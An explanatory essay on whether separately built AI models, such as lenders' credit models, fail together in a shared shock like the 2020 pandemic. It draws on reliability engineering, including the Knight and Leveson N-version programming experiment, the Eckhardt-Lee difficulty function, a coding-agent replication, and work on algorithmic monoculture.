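# Would separately built AI systems fail together in one shared shock?

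## What it means for separately built systems to fail together

Ten hypothetical lenders each build a model to estimate how likely a borrower is to stop repaying a loan. Each lender uses its own staff, software and customer records, and none sees the others' work. But the records all cover the same calm years, when unemployment was low and most people repaid their loans. Then a pandemic closes the economy within a few weeks, and the lenders have to use their models in conditions that appear nowhere in the records. Many organisations are now in a similar position, with AI models that different teams trained separately and mostly on data from normal times. The question is how many independent estimates ten such models effectively provide when the economy closes.

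Something close to this happened in the United States in 2020. During the Great Recession, mortgage delinquencies had closely followed the unemployment rate, according to a March 2021 note from the Federal Reserve (2021), so a model fitted to that history would predict a jump in defaults when unemployment jumped. In 2020 unemployment jumped, but delinquencies on mortgages and car loans fell. Cherry et al. (2021) estimated that, given local economic conditions and borrowers' credit profiles, the mortgage default rate should have peaked at 6.8 percent. The actual rate averaged below 2 percent. Comparing a peak with an average somewhat overstates the gap, but they still estimate that there were 1.5 to 2.5 million "missing" defaults. By August, credit modelling teams across the country were all refitting their models at once, according to *COVID-19 Broke My Credit Loss Model* (deRitis, 2020).

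### Redundancy, common-mode failure and distribution shift

Engineers protect a system against the failure of a part by installing more parts than the job needs, which is called redundancy. Two pressure sensors on one vessel are redundant if either can raise the alarm alone. But if both draw from the same pipe and the pipe clogs, neither can measure the vessel's pressure, so the second sensor adds no protection. This is a common-mode failure, in which one shared cause disables several components that were meant to back each other up. The sensor example comes from Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, which uses the broader term "common-cause failure", treats common-mode failure as a subcategory, and notes that almost five decades of analysis have produced no generally accepted definition.

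Engineers divide a shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause is what goes wrong, and the coupling factor is whatever makes several components vulnerable to it, such as the same design, software, procedures or environment. For the ten lenders, the pandemic is the root cause and the calm years in everyone's records are a coupling factor. Without some coupling factor, a pandemic would disrupt only a few of the models. If one lender's collapse causes another to collapse, engineers call that a cascading failure, which is excluded from the definition of common-cause failure that Rausand and Lundteigen consider perhaps the most comprehensive.

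Redundancy here is a property of the credit market as a whole, since no lender keeps nine rivals as backups. A sound borrower whom one lender wrongly refuses can apply to another, and a bank supervisor can tolerate one lender's bad model if the other nine are good. Nobody designed this protection, which is partly why nobody routinely checks whether it exists.

A shared shock is one event, such as a pandemic, a war or a market panic, that changes the inputs of many systems at the same time. For AI models, this causes distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) treats a program's failures as a set of inputs that it handles wrongly. The program's failure probability is the total probability of meeting an input in that set, so it changes when the mix of inputs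 changes, even if the program stays the same. For example, a lender's model that misjudges people on temporary layoff will look excellent when they are one applicant in two hundred and poor when they are one in five. The paper concludes that reliability always means reliability in a particular environment, and that tests in one environment do not allow a prediction for another. In 2020 lenders had a further problem, because the right answer for a given input had also changed. Newly unemployed borrowers no longer defaulted at the old rate.

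### What dependence does to the numbers

Suppose two systems each fail on a given case with probability p = 0.01. If the failures are independent, one system's failure doesn't change the probability that the other fails, and both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 cases. Ten independent systems would all fail together once in 10²⁰ cases, which is effectively never. The comfort people take from having many separate systems depends on this multiplication.

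Early advocates of building the same program several times assumed that the versions would fail independently. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) separates the modest assumption that independent teams will make different mistakes from the much stronger one that their programs will fail independently. It measures departures from the stronger assumption with a dependency factor, which is the actual rate of joint failure divided by the rate predicted by multiplying the programs' individual failure rates. A factor of 1 means independence, but values below 1 are possible. In one experiment, a fault in one program produced only wrong "1"s and a fault in its counterpart produced only wrong "0"s, so the two could never be wrong together.

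The usual way to put a shared cause into the sum is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It splits each component's failures in two. A fraction β comes from causes that take out every component at once, and the rest strike each component separately. For two systems,

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.000081. The total is about 0.00108, eleven times what it would be if failures were independent, and nearly all of it comes from the shared causes. This multiple grows as the systems become more reliable. At p = 0.001, with β unchanged, joint failure is about a hundred times as common as it would be if failures were independent. Adding more systems barely reduces the chance that all of them fail together. With ten systems, the second term nearly vanishes, but the first stays at 0.001.

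IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, puts β at 0.5 to 5 percent for logic units and 1 to 10 percent for sensors and end devices such as valves. These values come from a checklist whose scores seem a bit arbitrary, according to Rausand and Lundteigen. So 0.1 is the top of a range meant for industrial hardware, and nobody has derived a comparable range for credit models. At β = 0.005, the multiple would shrink from eleven to about one and a half. The beta-factor model is also crude, since it allows only for lone failures and the failure of the whole group. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own plant models use a finer method that assigns separate probabilities to two components failing, three failing and so on, according to its *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025). The commission keeps the beta factor for uses where data on common causes are scarce,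 as they are for AI.

A different measure suits the case where someone pools the models' outputs, as a supervisor might who averages ten forecasts of losses. Averaging works because errors cancel, and errors that move together do not cancel. If n forecasts have errors of equal variance σ², and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. For m independent forecasts it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

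m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which is the effective number of independent models. The result goes back to Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. For n = 10 and ρ = 0.6 it comes to 10/6.4, or about 1.6. Ten lenders' models would have the averaging value of fewer than two. Recruiting more lenders cannot repair this, because m never exceeds 1/ρ, here about 1.7.

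A correlation of 0.6 is plausible. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, cites a mean correlation of 0.60 between forecasts of *Time* magazine's yearly page sales by thirteen of its managers and sales staff, and reports values above 0.8 for economic modelling. But these are correlations between forecasts, and good forecasters agree partly because they are right. The formula requires error correlation, which is how far two models err on the same cases and in the same direction, beyond what a stated baseline predicts. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for nine language models from seven developers as they judged how one sentence bears on another. The mean was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. *SynthAVE* (2026) found that 21 model configurations checking product labels were equivalent to about 2.6 independent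 ones, with error correlations of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Both papers measured errors under ordinary conditions.

The two formulas can give opposite impressions of the same systems, so a low correlation of errors should not reassure anyone worried about a rare joint disaster. When failures are rare, β nearly equals the plain correlation of errors, ρ, which is therefore about 0.1 in the earlier example with β = 0.1. Ten models with that correlation are still worth about five independent models for averaging, but any two of them fail together eleven times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

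A correlation measured in calm times also doesn't show whether two systems would fail together in a shock. For example, two models might each fail on 0.5 percent of cases in calm months and on half of all cases in a shock month, with one month in a hundred bringing a shock. Suppose their failures are independent within each kind of month. A tester with data only from calm months would correctly report that the models failed independently. Over the long run, however, each model fails on about 1 percent of cases and both fail on about 0.25 percent, some 25 times the rate expected if their failures were independent overall.

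### Four routes to joint failure

Sometimes the systems are not really separate. Several lenders may buy the same credit score or adapt the same foundation model, a large general model on which many products are built. An error or outage at the supplier then affects all of them. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models that behave alike.

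Lenders with no supplier in common may still have trained their models on the same data. Ten models fitted to the same calm decade all lack data on turbulent periods, however differently they were built. Using different methods may also help less than one would hope. In Broomell and Budescu's mathematical treatment of two judges who see the same cues, the judgments are close whenever the cues are strongly correlated, even if the judges weigh them quite differently. Income, employment and credit history tend to move together, so a lender that stresses income and one that stresses credit history may refuse largely the same people.

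Some cases are hard for everyone. The owner of a newly opened restaurant with two years of irregular earnings is difficult to assess with any data or method, because the information that would settle the question does not exist yet. Reliability engineers describe this with a difficulty function, which gives the probability that a randomly chosen, separately built system fails on a given input. A shock can increase such cases from a small minority of applications to a large share.

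The remaining way for separately built systems to fail together is through shared live inputs, which doesn't require the models to be similar. In March 2020 the US Congress passed the CARES Act, a relief law that, among other things, changed what lenders report to credit bureaus. If a lender let a borrower off payments, it had to report the loan as current, unless the borrower was already behind, as the law firm Hunton explains in *CARES Act Imposes New Rules for Credit Reporting Under FCRA*. Credit files thus showed loans as current when borrowers weren't paying them. The New York Fed found that the scores of homeowners who took mortgage relief rose by 14 points on average over the pandemic, against seven for borrowers who did not, as Insurance Journal reported in *Fed Warns Credit Scores ‘May Lose Some Power’ After Covid* (2021). Part of the general rise may have been real. According to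 a second Federal Reserve (2021) note, from April, people with low scores were using less of their card limits, which raises a score. But scores rose more for the people who had stopped paying, and any model that took the score at face value also took in the distortion, whatever its design.

The routes matter separately because fixing one leaves the others open. A lender that changes its supplier still has the calm decade in its records. If it then adds data from an earlier crisis, the new model still receives the same misleading entry from the credit file.

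### Failing, erring and acting together

"Failing together" can mean three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next. The first is failing at the same time, when all the models' error rates rise in the same weeks. This alone may do limited harm. If five of the ten lenders' models predict too many defaults and five predict too few, a borrower refused by one lender can still try another, and a supervisor's average of the forecasts may stay close to the truth. The second is erring in the same direction, which is worse because averaging doesn't remove the error. The forecasts of 2020 look like this case, since predicted defaults were far above actual ones, but the predictions came from Cherry et al.'s own benchmark, not from any lender's model.

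Lenders whose models make the same error may still act differently. If ten models all overstate the danger, some lenders may cut their lending, while others let loan officers overrule the model or have enough spare capital to keep lending. Lenders can also act the same way when no model is wrong. If defaults are about to soar and ten accurate models all predict it, all ten lenders may stop lending in the same week, leaving borrowers no better off than if the models had been wrong.

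There are three competing views on how separately built AI systems would fail in a shared shock. The first, from reliability engineering, is that separate development never made failures independent, even for ordinary software, because different builders struggle with the same problems. The second is that AI systems fail alike mainly because they depend on a few suppliers and much the same data, which builders could in principle change. The third is that the failures would scatter, since models that agree on familiar cases may disagree on strange ones, or would at least be no worse than those of the human experts the models replace, who also went to the same schools and read the same reports. Proponents of these views disagree about whether error correlation rises or falls when the data change, and whether the fair comparison is with independent failures or with human ones. They also disagree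 about how often shared errors become shared actions, and whether forced diversity (requiring systems to differ in method, data or function) gives protection that separate teams alone do not.

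## The view from reliability engineering: separate development does not make failures independent

Reliability engineers base their case on an experiment with computer programs and a short piece of algebra. Both came out of an attempt to make failures independent. In 1978 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which N teams each write a program from the same specification without consulting one another. All N programs run on every input, and a voter passes on the answer most of them give. If one program mishandles a case, the others outvote it.

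If three programs each fail independently with probability p, a majority vote goes wrong only when at least two of them fail, which has probability 3p² − 2p³. For p = 0.001, that is about three in a million, over 300 times lower than for a single program. Advocates also expected to save money, because each program could be less reliable than a lone program would have to be, and testers could run two versions on huge numbers of inputs and treat agreement as proof of correctness. One proposal was to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) collected these arguments and described real systems that already relied on the idea. The Airbus A310 had two different programs controlling its slats and flaps. Swedish State Railways had two controlling signals around Gothenburg,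 and the lights turned red if the programs disagreed. Neither arrangement could catch an error if both programs made the same mistake, because their outputs would still agree.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson suspected that people working apart tend to make the same mistakes because some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. To test this, they had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write the same program. It was a small anti-missile system of a kind that had come from an aerospace company. The program read up to 100 radar points, checked fifteen mostly geometrical conditions (such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius) and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produced 241 yes-or-no values, and a program failed a test if it crashed or got any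 value wrong.

The researchers took some care to avoid causing shared failures through the experiment's design. They rewrote the specification to fix ambiguities that an earlier experiment had exposed. They told the students not to discuss the work and answered questions only by email. Before entering the experiment, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

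The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. The worst failed on 9,656 of the million cases, which is less than one percent. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those.

Is 1,255 a lot? Some coincidences would occur even if the failures were independent, so the count needs a null model, a baseline that says how much agreement to expect from independent programs. If program i fails with probability pᵢ, the chance that no program fails on a given case is

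P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

The chance P₁ that exactly one program fails is the sum of 27 similar products, each with one program failing and the rest succeeding. The chance that at least two fail is then 1 − P₀ − P₁, and multiplying it by a million gives the expected number of such cases.

A quicker calculation gives nearly the same number. If two programs fail independently, a and b times in a million cases, they should fail together in about ab/1,000,000 cases. For the two worst programs, with 9,656 and 2,297 failures, that is about 22. Summing this over all 351 pairs gives roughly 128, and correcting for cases counted more than once brings it to about 127. The actual number was ten times that. The standard deviation of such a count is about √127, or 11, so the actual number was about a hundred standard deviations above the expected one. Knight and Leveson calculated z = 100.51,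 and any value over 2.33 would have led them to reject independence at the 99 percent level.

One Virginia program failed 323 times, and a particular Irvine program failed in all of those cases too. If their failures had been independent, we would expect the two to fail together less than once. The programs came from different universities, so the shared failures did not come from habits students learned in the same classroom.

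One of the shared faults concerned three points on a straight line. A programmer can test for this by taking one point as the corner of an angle and measuring the angle to the other two. The points are in line if the angle is 180 degrees, which puts the corner between the other two, or zero, which puts it at one end. More than one student left out the same one of these cases, though nothing in the specification misled them. As a result, one program failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

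A shared fault does not always produce a shared failure, however. Four students compared the cosines of angles where they should have compared the angles themselves, which goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers off. Their programs failed between 71 and 206 times each because of this fault, but it made more than one program fail on the same case only eight times. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, also found apparently different mistakes that made programs fail together, because certain special inputs cause trouble in several parts of the solution at once. This makes it hard to judge independence by inspecting how systems were built. Ten lenders' models could each have a different weakness and still all misjudge the owner of the newly opened restaurant.

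### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticised the experiment for several years. Knight and Leveson quoted their objections and answered them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Avizienis argued that N-version programming is a rigorous discipline and that the experiment had only measured the work of casual classroom programmers. He conjectured that a proper process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed his published definition of the method, and that their programs were much more reliable than those for which his group at UCLA had published failure rates. In one of the UCLA experiments, the average program failed on 27 percent of its test cases, though Knight and Leveson conceded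 that the cases may have been chosen to be difficult. Leveson had also found in another study that extensive testing tended to miss the faults that caused correlated failures. A plausible reason is that testers can overlook the same special cases as programmers.

The critics also thought the problem was too small to allow much diversity. Its specification ran to six pages, compared with 64 for a later UCLA experiment with flight-control software. But both programs were tiny by industrial standards, and the UCLA specification was longer because it prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which leaves programmers less room to differ.

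Before acceptance, the UCLA team removed 82 faults from six programs and found only one identical pair among them, which Avizienis and Lyu took as evidence that similar errors are rare. Knight and Leveson replied that the team should have counted joint failures, because a voter compares outputs, and that they could find no sign that the team had tested for independence. The faults in their own study support counting joint failures, since a mistake that four students shared hardly ever caused one, while unrelated mistakes sometimes did.

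Joseph's complaint about the definition of failure seems more interesting. He said that the experiment counted any joint failure, whereas a voting system gives a wrong answer only if several programs make *similar* errors. He has a point about systems with a safe fallback. If two signalling programs fail in different ways, they disagree, and the lights turn red. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which stops giving answers has also failed, but whether that is true depends on what the system is for. Their better reply was that the results did not change when they repeated the voting separately on each of the 241 outputs, as a critic had suggested.

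The most persuasive answer came from a later experiment led by Dave Eckhardt of NASA, whose team included Kelly, one of the critics. Programmers at four universities wrote 20 programs, using a method close to the one UCLA recommended, and the team ran them on 921,000 inputs. The team, too, concluded that the failures were not independent.

These experiments don't settle how far the finding extends. Knight and Leveson said it was conditional on their application, and all of the experiments used students and small programs. Voting still helped in their data. Groups of three voting programs failed at a rate of about 0.00004, against 0.0007 for single programs, an improvement of roughly seventeen times. If the failures had been independent, the individual rates would imply an improvement of more than 600 times, so multiplying those rates would have greatly overstated the benefit of redundancy.

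### Why unequal difficulty is enough

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains how programs written by separate teams can fail together, even if the teams have no contact and nothing in common except the task.

The model starts with all the programs that competent teams might have written for a given job. The difficulty function θ(x) is the share of those programs that fail on input x. The model represents separate development as picking two programs from this population at random, each independently of the other. On any particular input x, the two programs fail independently, so the chance that both fail is θ(x)².

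But nobody knows in advance which input will arrive. Averaging over all the inputs that the programs might meet, the chance that one program fails is E[θ], and the chance that both fail is E[θ²]. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Rearranging gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the probability of joint failure that independence would give. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs. Because a variance cannot be negative, joint failure is never rarer than independence predicts. It matches that prediction only if θ is the same for every input, meaning all inputs are equally hard.

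Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with two coins. Suppose each comes up tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Either coin on its own comes up tails half the time. Both come up tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 expected of independent coins. The coins don't influence each other, but seeing one come up tails makes it more likely that the condition favouring tails holds, and so that the other coin will come up tails too.

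The same reasoning applies to a failed program, and *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) gives a formula for it. If the first program has failed on an input, the chance that the second fails on the same input is E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ]. The Var(θ)/E[θ] term appears because the first failure is evidence that the input is hard.

The result is an average over all the pairs of programs that might have been written, so a particular pair can do better and may even have no failures in common. It also doesn't establish how large the variance is in practice. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on that and used invented distributions. In one of them, the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. Even with such mild differences in difficulty, it would take seventeen voting programs to bring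 the failure rate below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough if the programs failed independently.

They also found a threshold at θ = 0.5. Adding programs makes the majority more likely to be right when fewer than half of all possible programs fail on an input, and more likely to be wrong when more than half do. If 60 percent fail, a single program is wrong 60 percent of the time, and a majority vote among three is wrong about 65 percent of the time.

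### What a shock does to the figures

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that the mix of inputs stays the same over time, but a shock changes it. The formula can still be applied separately to calm times and to the shock, treating them as two environments with different mixes of the same cases.

Take two separately built lending models and suppose there are only two kinds of applicant. On easy cases θ = 0.001, and on hard cases θ = 0.3. In calm times 1 percent of cases are hard. Then a pandemic arrives and half of them are. Neither model changes, and nor does the difficulty of any given case. In calm times,

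E[θ] = 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.00399

E[θ²] = 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.3² ≈ 0.0009

If the two models failed independently, they would fail together with probability 0.00399², or about 0.000016. The actual rate of joint failure is about 57 times higher. The right-hand column below shows the same calculation with half the cases hard, and the bottom row shows the correlation between the two models' failures.

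| | Calm times | Shock |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hard cases | 1% | 50% |
| Chance that one model fails | 0.0040 | 0.1505 |
| Chance that both fail | 0.0009 | 0.0450 |
| Chance that both would fail if independent | 0.000016 | 0.0227 |
| Actual rate divided by independent rate | 57 | 2 |
| Chance that the second fails if the first has | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Correlation of failures | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Joint failure becomes fifty times as common, rising from about one case in 1,100 to one in 22. Yet the two models have become more independent by the usual measures of dependence. The ratio of the joint failure rate to the rate expected under independence falls from 57 to 2, and the correlation falls as well. With ten such models, the effective number of independent models would rise from 3.3 to 3.9.

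When failures are rare, a joint failure almost always has a special cause, such as a hard case. When each model fails 15 percent of the time, many joint failures would happen by coincidence. If the shock made every case hard, difficulty would no longer vary, so the failures would be perfectly independent. Even so, both models would fail on 9 percent of cases, the highest joint failure rate of all.

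The rate of joint failure matters because people are harmed when the systems fail together. A creditworthy borrower whom both lenders refuse goes without a loan, whether or not the refusals were statistically independent. So a study finding that models' errors were less correlated in 2020 than in 2019 does not by itself show that the models gave better protection in 2020, because protection also depends on how often each model failed.

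The ratio matters because it shows how much there is to gain from making the models' failures independent. In calm times that would eliminate 98 percent of joint failures in this example. In the shock it would eliminate only half, bringing the rate down from 0.045 to 0.023, and the other half would remain because each model has become so unreliable. Past that point it would help more to improve the individual models, or to notice the shock and stop relying on them. (Deliberately different methods could in theory do better than independence, as Littlewood and Miller showed in 1989, if the cases that are hard for one method are easy for another.)

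These results depend on the figure of 0.3, which is invented. At θ = 0.3, three lenders in ten fail on a hard case on average, and all ten fail only about six times in a million. A borrower wrongly refused by one lender will usually find another that decides correctly. At θ = 0.95, all ten fail on 60 percent of hard cases, so borrowers have hardly any protection left. The algebra doesn't establish which value is closer to a real pandemic or market panic. It does show that a shock can multiply joint failures just by making hard cases more common, even if the builders have nothing in common.

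### The same experiment with coding agents

In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems in place of students, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to five coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test software largely by themselves. The agents ran on 23 models from several developers, and each combination of agent and model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Most of the rejected attempts had produced no usable program.

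The researchers ran the 48 programs on a million random cases. Twenty-seven programs never failed and 21 failed at least once, the same number as in 1986. (The paper gives 24 for 1986, but the original table lists 21.) Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with 115.36 expected if failures were independent (z = 29.20).

One very bad program inflated the expected number of joint failures here, which makes the agents look better than they should in a comparison with 1986. Joint failures were 3.7 times the expected number here and ten times the expected number in 1986. The bad program failed 10,469 times, so some of its failures were bound to coincide with those of other programs by chance. Going by the published averages, it accounts for about 85 of the 115 expected coincidences. The Rust programs alone had 419 joint failures, where five would be expected if failures were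 independent, and the Pascal programs also had 419, where fewer than three would be expected.

Most of the failures came from one geometry mistake. Two of the fifteen conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, so the program must find the *smallest* circle that contains them. Many of the agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points. The two circles are the same if all the triangle's angles are less than 90 degrees. But when the points lie nearly in a line, the circle through all three can be enormous, while a much smaller one, with the longest side as its diameter, contains them. Programs with this fault therefore reported that the points did not fit when they did.

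Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits a smaller group of faults, where the text was unclear about how to measure an angle. It doesn't fit the circle error very well, because their own analysis describes that error as an incorrect shortcut. This matters in practice because a better specification removes ambiguity but doesn't make a wrong shortcut less tempting.

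Changing the agent or the programming language did little to make the programs' failures independent. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 87 of the 158 pairs written by different agents (55%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of the 52 pairs written by the same agent (65%).

Voting still helped. The researchers formed every possible group of three programs, 17,296 in all, and the average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group. They call this the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. Sixty-eight percent of the groups never failed, compared with 56 percent of the single programs, but the groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures each, close to the 419 of a typical faulty program. Voting protected very well against the one very bad program, because the other two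 members of a group could outvote it, but it did not reduce failures when two of the three members had made the circle mistake.

These programs may not have been fully separate, though. The same model wrote up to three of them, and Ron and colleagues list overlapping model families and shared training data among the possible explanations for the result. The specification has also been public for forty years, so the models may have seen it or discussions of it. With students, it was at least clear that nobody had copied. Here, a common source would produce much the same results as a common difficulty, so the experiment cannot distinguish them. It also covers a single task, with only one attempt per combination.

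### From programs to trained models

The algebra applies easily to trained models because nothing in it refers to code. For the ten lenders, the population consists of every model that a competent team might have fitted to the records of the calm decade, and θ(x) is the share of those models that would misjudge applicant x. (Researchers who test language models call a similar quantity item difficulty.) The formula still holds when all the lenders have similar records. The similarity raises θ for every lender at once, for the applicants about whom the records contain little information.

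Testing can make this worse. Popov and Littlewood modelled what happens when developers find and fix faults in several versions of a program. Fixing faults can only lower θ, but it may increase or reduce the variation in θ between inputs. If all the versions go through the same tests, they all end up correct on the tested inputs, and any remaining failures are on other inputs. The parallel with trained models is loose, because developers don't repair them one case at a time. Still, if ten lenders all check their models against data from the same calm years, the models will all become good at assessing the same ordinary applicants.

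The measured numbers carry over less well. Two systems cannot fail together more often than one of them fails, so joint failures can be at most 1/p times as common as independence predicts, where p is the failure rate of a single system. The students' programs failed so rarely that very large ratios were possible. For models that each misjudge a fifth of applicants, the ratio cannot exceed five, so a small ratio would not mean that they are safer than the 1986 programs.

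Programs also have a specification that fixes the right answer for every input. Whether three points lie on a line, for example, does not change in a pandemic. A lender's model, by contrast, has to predict what borrowers will do, which can change, as it did in 2020. The shock in the worked example changed the mix of cases but did not change θ(x). A real shock can change both, and every model can start to fail on a case that they all used to get right. So the example may well understate the danger, though a shock could also make some difficult cases easy.

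Another difference is that Eckhardt and Lee's formula treats a program's output as either right or wrong, while a forecast's error has a size and a direction. The formula counts two failures on the same input as a joint failure even if the errors point in opposite directions. For forecasts, the useful counterpart of θ(x) is the average error that separately built models would make on case x, which pooling their forecasts cannot remove.

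Neither experiment included anything like a shock. Knight and Leveson described each of their million cases as an unusual event, such as a new object coming into the radar's view, and estimated that a system in use would take about twenty years to meet that many. But they drew all the cases from one unchanging distribution, as did the 2026 repetition. The experiments are good evidence that separately built systems share failures when conditions are stable. The claim that joint failures multiply in a shock rests on the algebra and the assumption that a shock makes hard cases more common.

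The model also assumes that each team's program is a separate draw from the population, which is its most doubtful assumption for AI systems. If two lenders adapt the same foundation model, the probability that both fail on a given applicant is higher than θ(x)², so their overall rate of joint failure exceeds even E[θ²]. The formula gives the rate for systems whose builders worked separately, and any supplier they share raises the rate further.

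## The view that few suppliers and shared data make AI systems fail alike

Eckhardt and Lee's formula describes builders who share only the task. People who worry about algorithmic monoculture think that few organisations using AI are that independent, and that many joint failures would come from what firms choose to buy.

Financial regulators are the most prominent supporters of this view. Gary Gensler, who later chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and Lily Bailey argued in 2020 that deep learning could make financial firms' models more uniform. *ECB Sounds the Alarm on AI in Finance* (Chmiel, 2024) reports that the European Central Bank (ECB) warned in May 2024 of herding and of overreliance on a few AI providers. The European Systemic Risk Board (2025), which monitors risks to the EU's whole financial system, ranked the features of AI that could worsen those risks. It put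 concentration among providers second, behind the difficulty of monitoring AI systems.

### Why firms choose the same model

Large AI suppliers tend to get larger. In VoxEU's *How AI can undermine financial stability*, the economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann point out that the business depends on scarce specialised computers, skilled people and data, and that having more of one makes it easier to get the others. Danielsson and Uthemann expect a few large vendors to dominate financial AI and make booms and busts worse.

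Buyers such as lenders might share a model even when they know that sharing is risky. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that each firm can gain by adopting a shared algorithm even though all of them end up worse off. Their argument applies to routine hiring, so it doesn't depend on a shock.

Suppose two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters or with an algorithm from the only vendor. The recruiters at the two firms make independent mistakes, but the algorithm gives both firms the same list. The firms hire in random order. The first takes the top candidate on its list, and the second takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its own list.

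For example, suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. The rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides the ranking's probability by a fixed factor. With a factor of 2 for the recruiters and 2.15 for the algorithm, the recruiters put the best candidate first 57 percent of the time and the algorithm 59 percent. The table shows a firm's expected gain before it knows which firm will hire first.

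| | Rival uses recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses recruiters | 6.21 | 6.15 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.36 | 6.17 |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then gets 6.17 on average, less than the 6.21 it would have got if both had kept their recruiters. The firm that hires first rises from 7.14 to 7.33, but the firm that hires second drops from 5.27 to 5.00, because it takes the next name on the list its rival has just used instead of getting a fresh opinion on who is left.

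The two firms are also more likely to both miss the best candidate when they share the algorithm, even though it is more accurate than either firm's recruiters. Both firms miss the best candidate whenever the algorithm's list puts that person last, which happens 12.9 percent of the time. With two sets of recruiters, both firms miss the best candidate 11.6 percent of the time.

Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower. They prove that it can arise whenever two conditions hold. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must still be better, on average, than the second candidate on that list. Second, a firm that hires after another must do better when the earlier firm used a less accurate ranking.

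The proof starts with an algorithm that is exactly as accurate as the recruiters. A firm whose rival uses this algorithm would rather rely on its own recruiters, because it values an independent opinion. If the algorithm were nearly perfect, the firm would rather adopt it too. At some accuracy in between, the firm does equally well with the algorithm or its own recruiters. But it would do better if both firms used recruiters, because a rival with a less accurate ranking leaves better candidates behind. If the algorithm is very slightly more accurate than that, each firm strictly prefers to adopt it, even though both end up worse off than if both used recruiters.

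The theorem proves that such an algorithm exists, but many shared algorithms would do no harm. In the example above, both firms benefit from sharing once the algorithm puts the best candidate first a little more than 60 percent of the time. Whether the theorem's conditions hold depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. They always hold in the Mallows model, and for three candidates whose scores contain normally distributed errors. But Kleinberg and Raghavan also found a case with fifteen candidates in which a firm does better with its rival's list than with an equally accurate list of its own. In another standard model, the Plackett-Luce model, sharing makes no difference.

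Most of the losses they calculated are small. One example gives a loss of about 4 percent, and in another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. They can construct worse cases, in which bad hires cost more than they produce and the total value turns negative. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the possible loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

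Firms would find these losses hard to notice, which matters more for a shared shock. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that the losses can persist at a low level without a disruption that draws attention to them. Each firm would find in its own tests that the algorithm is better than its recruiters. Firms could therefore converge on one model during calm years and see no clear sign of trouble until a pandemic or panic makes it fail for all of them.

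### Who gets rejected everywhere

Monoculture can harm an applicant directly, since a model that misjudges her at one firm may misjudge her at every other firm that uses it. Rishi Bommasani and his colleagues asked in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) whether monoculture leads to "outcome homogenization", in which the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker.

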